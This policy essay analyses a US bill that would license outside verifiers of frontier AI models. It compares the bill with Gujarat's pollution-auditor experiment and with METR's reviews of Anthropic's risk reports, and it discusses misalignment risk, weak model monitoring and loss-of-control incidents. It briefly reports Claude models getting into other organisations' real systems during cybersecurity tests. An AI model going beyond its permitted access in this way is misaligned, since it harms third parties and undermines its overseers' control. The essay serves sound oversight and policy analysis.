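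Verifiers would get far better access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. A developer would have to give the verifier access to whatever unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, or face fines of up to $1 million per day of violation. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The public would get a redacted copy. If a state or federal attorney general thought the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary would review them.

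A verifier could lose its licence if it misled the government about its methods, failed to follow them, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. It could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be poorly controlled, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Revocation would be the main penalty for careless work, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct.

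Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if lives were in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is wider than California's because it includes any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Members of the public could also file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert the government before the developer noticed anything.

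These provisions would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would be subject to neither the verifiers nor the bill's emergency powers.

### What the Commerce Secretary could do alone

The Commerce Secretary would not need an outside verifier to confirm an emergency before suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a present or impending danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule that official's advice. A licensed verifier that found such a danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within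 72 hours, which could start the process, but a finding of no danger would not prevent the Secretary from acting.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days and would require only a preliminary determination, with no technical assessment. If the danger left no time, the developer would get no warning. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would also decide the outcome. Courts could not review the order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

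The government's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June lasted 18 days. A Secretary could repeat it with a provisional order and withdraw the order before any judge looked at the evidence. Four congressional committees would get a copy of the order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish the decision to withdraw the order, but not the order itself.

The bill does limit the government in other ways. A final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis, and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. If an export-control directive like the one in June rested on that ground, the developer could ignore it and sue. But the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the federal government's own lawful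 activities, so licensed verifiers would have little say over an AI system the government was running.

### The argument over competition

Supporters think competition will keep the verifiers' methods up to date. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, praises the bill for licensing competing organisations that can improve their methods, and for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill's flexibility, since Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law that would then go out of date. This is a good argument, because the AI institutes' network took about 20 months to agree on its first common guidance, and models changed a great deal in that time.

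However, the verifiers would compete for clients, and the bill does not require two of them to examine the same claim. A developer would have to hire only one, so the public might hear only one licensed opinion about its models. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, including after an incident, but would not have to, and the bill does not require a different verifier to do it.

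The July bill would also remove another source of second opinions, because it would bar states from imposing their own auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers. The draft that preceded it would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the bill's ban has no end date.

The main objection to letting developers choose is that they will look for a lenient verifier. A developer that knew which verifiers were lenient would need only one of them, just as a government that can act on any one confirmation needs only one. More competition would therefore make the verdict less reliable. If each verifier independently has a 0.2 chance of being willing to overlook a serious problem, going from one verifier to five raises the chance of a false clean report from 0.2 to 0.67.

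Supporters can answer that a verifier caught doing this would lose its licence and all its clients. Whether that threat is enough depends on how often the government catches careless verifiers and how much a verifier gains by pleasing its client in the meantime.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested a very similar arrangement on factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator. The High Court created the scheme in 1996 with safeguards much like those in the FRONTIER Act. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years and can decertify any that file false reports, and no auditor may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

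Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

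#### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor chosen at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund tied auditors' pay to their accuracy in these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

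Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

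The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the drop did not come from the draw bringing in better auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' figures still bunched under the limit more than the back-check figures did.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants appear to have made the largest cuts, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate, which dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. Honest reports had an effect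 partly because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants.

#### What follows for the choice of auditor

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Who pays | The plant | Central fund, at a fixed rate | Not specified |
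| Who repeats the work | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, on a random 20% of readings | A verifier, if the Under Secretary asks |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher fee in the second year | None |
| Penalty for false reports | Loss of certificate | Loss of certificate | Loss of licence |

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on licences alone. Gujarat's auditors made up readings even though they could lose their certificates. A defender of the FRONTIER Act could fairly reply that Gujarat's regulator hardly read the reports, and that an attentive Under Secretary would deter more cheating. But the regulator had stopped reading them carefully because it thought them worthless, and an Under Secretary who kept receiving reassuring reports might also stop reading them carefully.

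Duflo and colleagues could not show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, because they introduced the new rules as a package and their sample was too small to test each part separately. They think the parts depend on one another, since central payment would do little if a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and back-checks would do little if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

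Other markets show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US securities regulator urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress instead set up a body to oversee auditors, and companies continued to choose their own auditors.

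### From factory chimneys to AI logs

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because factories keep polluting, so a second team with the same equipment can repeat the measurement ten days later. An AI incident happens once, and although a second verifier can test the model again, it has to rely on existing records to find out what the model did during the incident. The nearest equivalent of a back-check would be to compare the developer's logs with records that somebody else kept.

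Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so no auditor depended on one client. Probably only a handful of companies would count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act, so a verifier could lose most of its income by offending one of them. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence if nobody else could do the work. The bill would require congressional auditors to report each year on the number and independence of verifiers, which might at least reveal the problem.

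Another difficulty is that repeating an AI verifier's work could expose secrets to more people, whereas the colleges in Gujarat needed only permission to enter a factory and take samples. No one in Gujarat had to work quickly either, so the experiment cannot show whether auditors who tell the truth over two years would also get the right answer in a day.

The experiment also tested only one kind of lie. Gujarat's auditors falsely reported that plants were complying because their clients wanted to hear it. A verifier chosen by a developer would have the same motive to deny a real emergency. If the government made a false emergency claim, it would be the one pressuring the verifier, because the Under Secretary could threaten the verifier's licence. The researchers who randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat had no stake in which auditor a plant got, but a Commerce Department that wanted to shut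 down a model might care a great deal about which verifier was assigned.

A public lottery would deal with much of this, since neither the developer nor the government could choose the verifier. Congress could require the Secretary to draw a verifier from the licensed list on the day of a provisional order, excluding the developer's own verifier, and to end the order early unless the drawn verifier confirmed the danger. Verifiers' staff would need security clearance and agreed access in advance. A levy on developers could pay for the lottery system, and the bill already charges large developers a registration fee. The lottery would still fail if the government had licensed only verifiers it expected to agree with it, so the Under Secretary should not be able to remove any verifier from the list while an emergency order was in force.

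### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Developers in the United States already admit outside reviewers voluntarily, and METR's recent work on Anthropic is an example in which both sides were reasonably cooperative. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

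Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but more because of the models' limited abilities than because of any safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the examples private, but anyone who relied on the public report, including another verifier, would have been too confident in the monitoring.

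#### More access, less to publish

METR saw much more evidence for its next two reports, published on 5 November, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

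In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public and private versions of Anthropic's report again differed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two in the public version but conceded in the private one that it might plausibly be more. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

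Preparing for METR's outside review also helped Anthropic find a mistake of its own. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. In August, before METR had read any transcripts, Anthropic staff assembling them for the review found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

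#### How independent METR is

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

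METR's published doubts suggest that these ties have not silenced it. When it reviewed Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) issued an updated review and expected the company to revise the public report to match, so criticism can have some effect. But METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to run, which would strain the relationship most. The FRONTIER Act answers part of Gyges's objection because a developer could not arbitrarily withdraw a verifier's access, though it could still hire a different verifier for the next assessment.

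#### Grading the assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale showing how much a verifier had been able to check. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit to continuous verification meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's October review, based on one document written by Anthropic, would belong near the bottom. The November reports drew on much more non-public data and would probably rank higher, although the redactions make this hard for outsiders to judge.

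Putting such a grade beside any finding about an emergency would help a minister, because "confirmed" at the lowest level might mean only that somebody had read the claimant's own account and found it plausible. A verifier that starts from nothing is unlikely to do much better in the first day. A developer's regular verifier could, because it would already know the systems and have access to the logs. The regular verifier could therefore help a randomly drawn one find the records quickly, and the drawn verifier would reach its own verdict.
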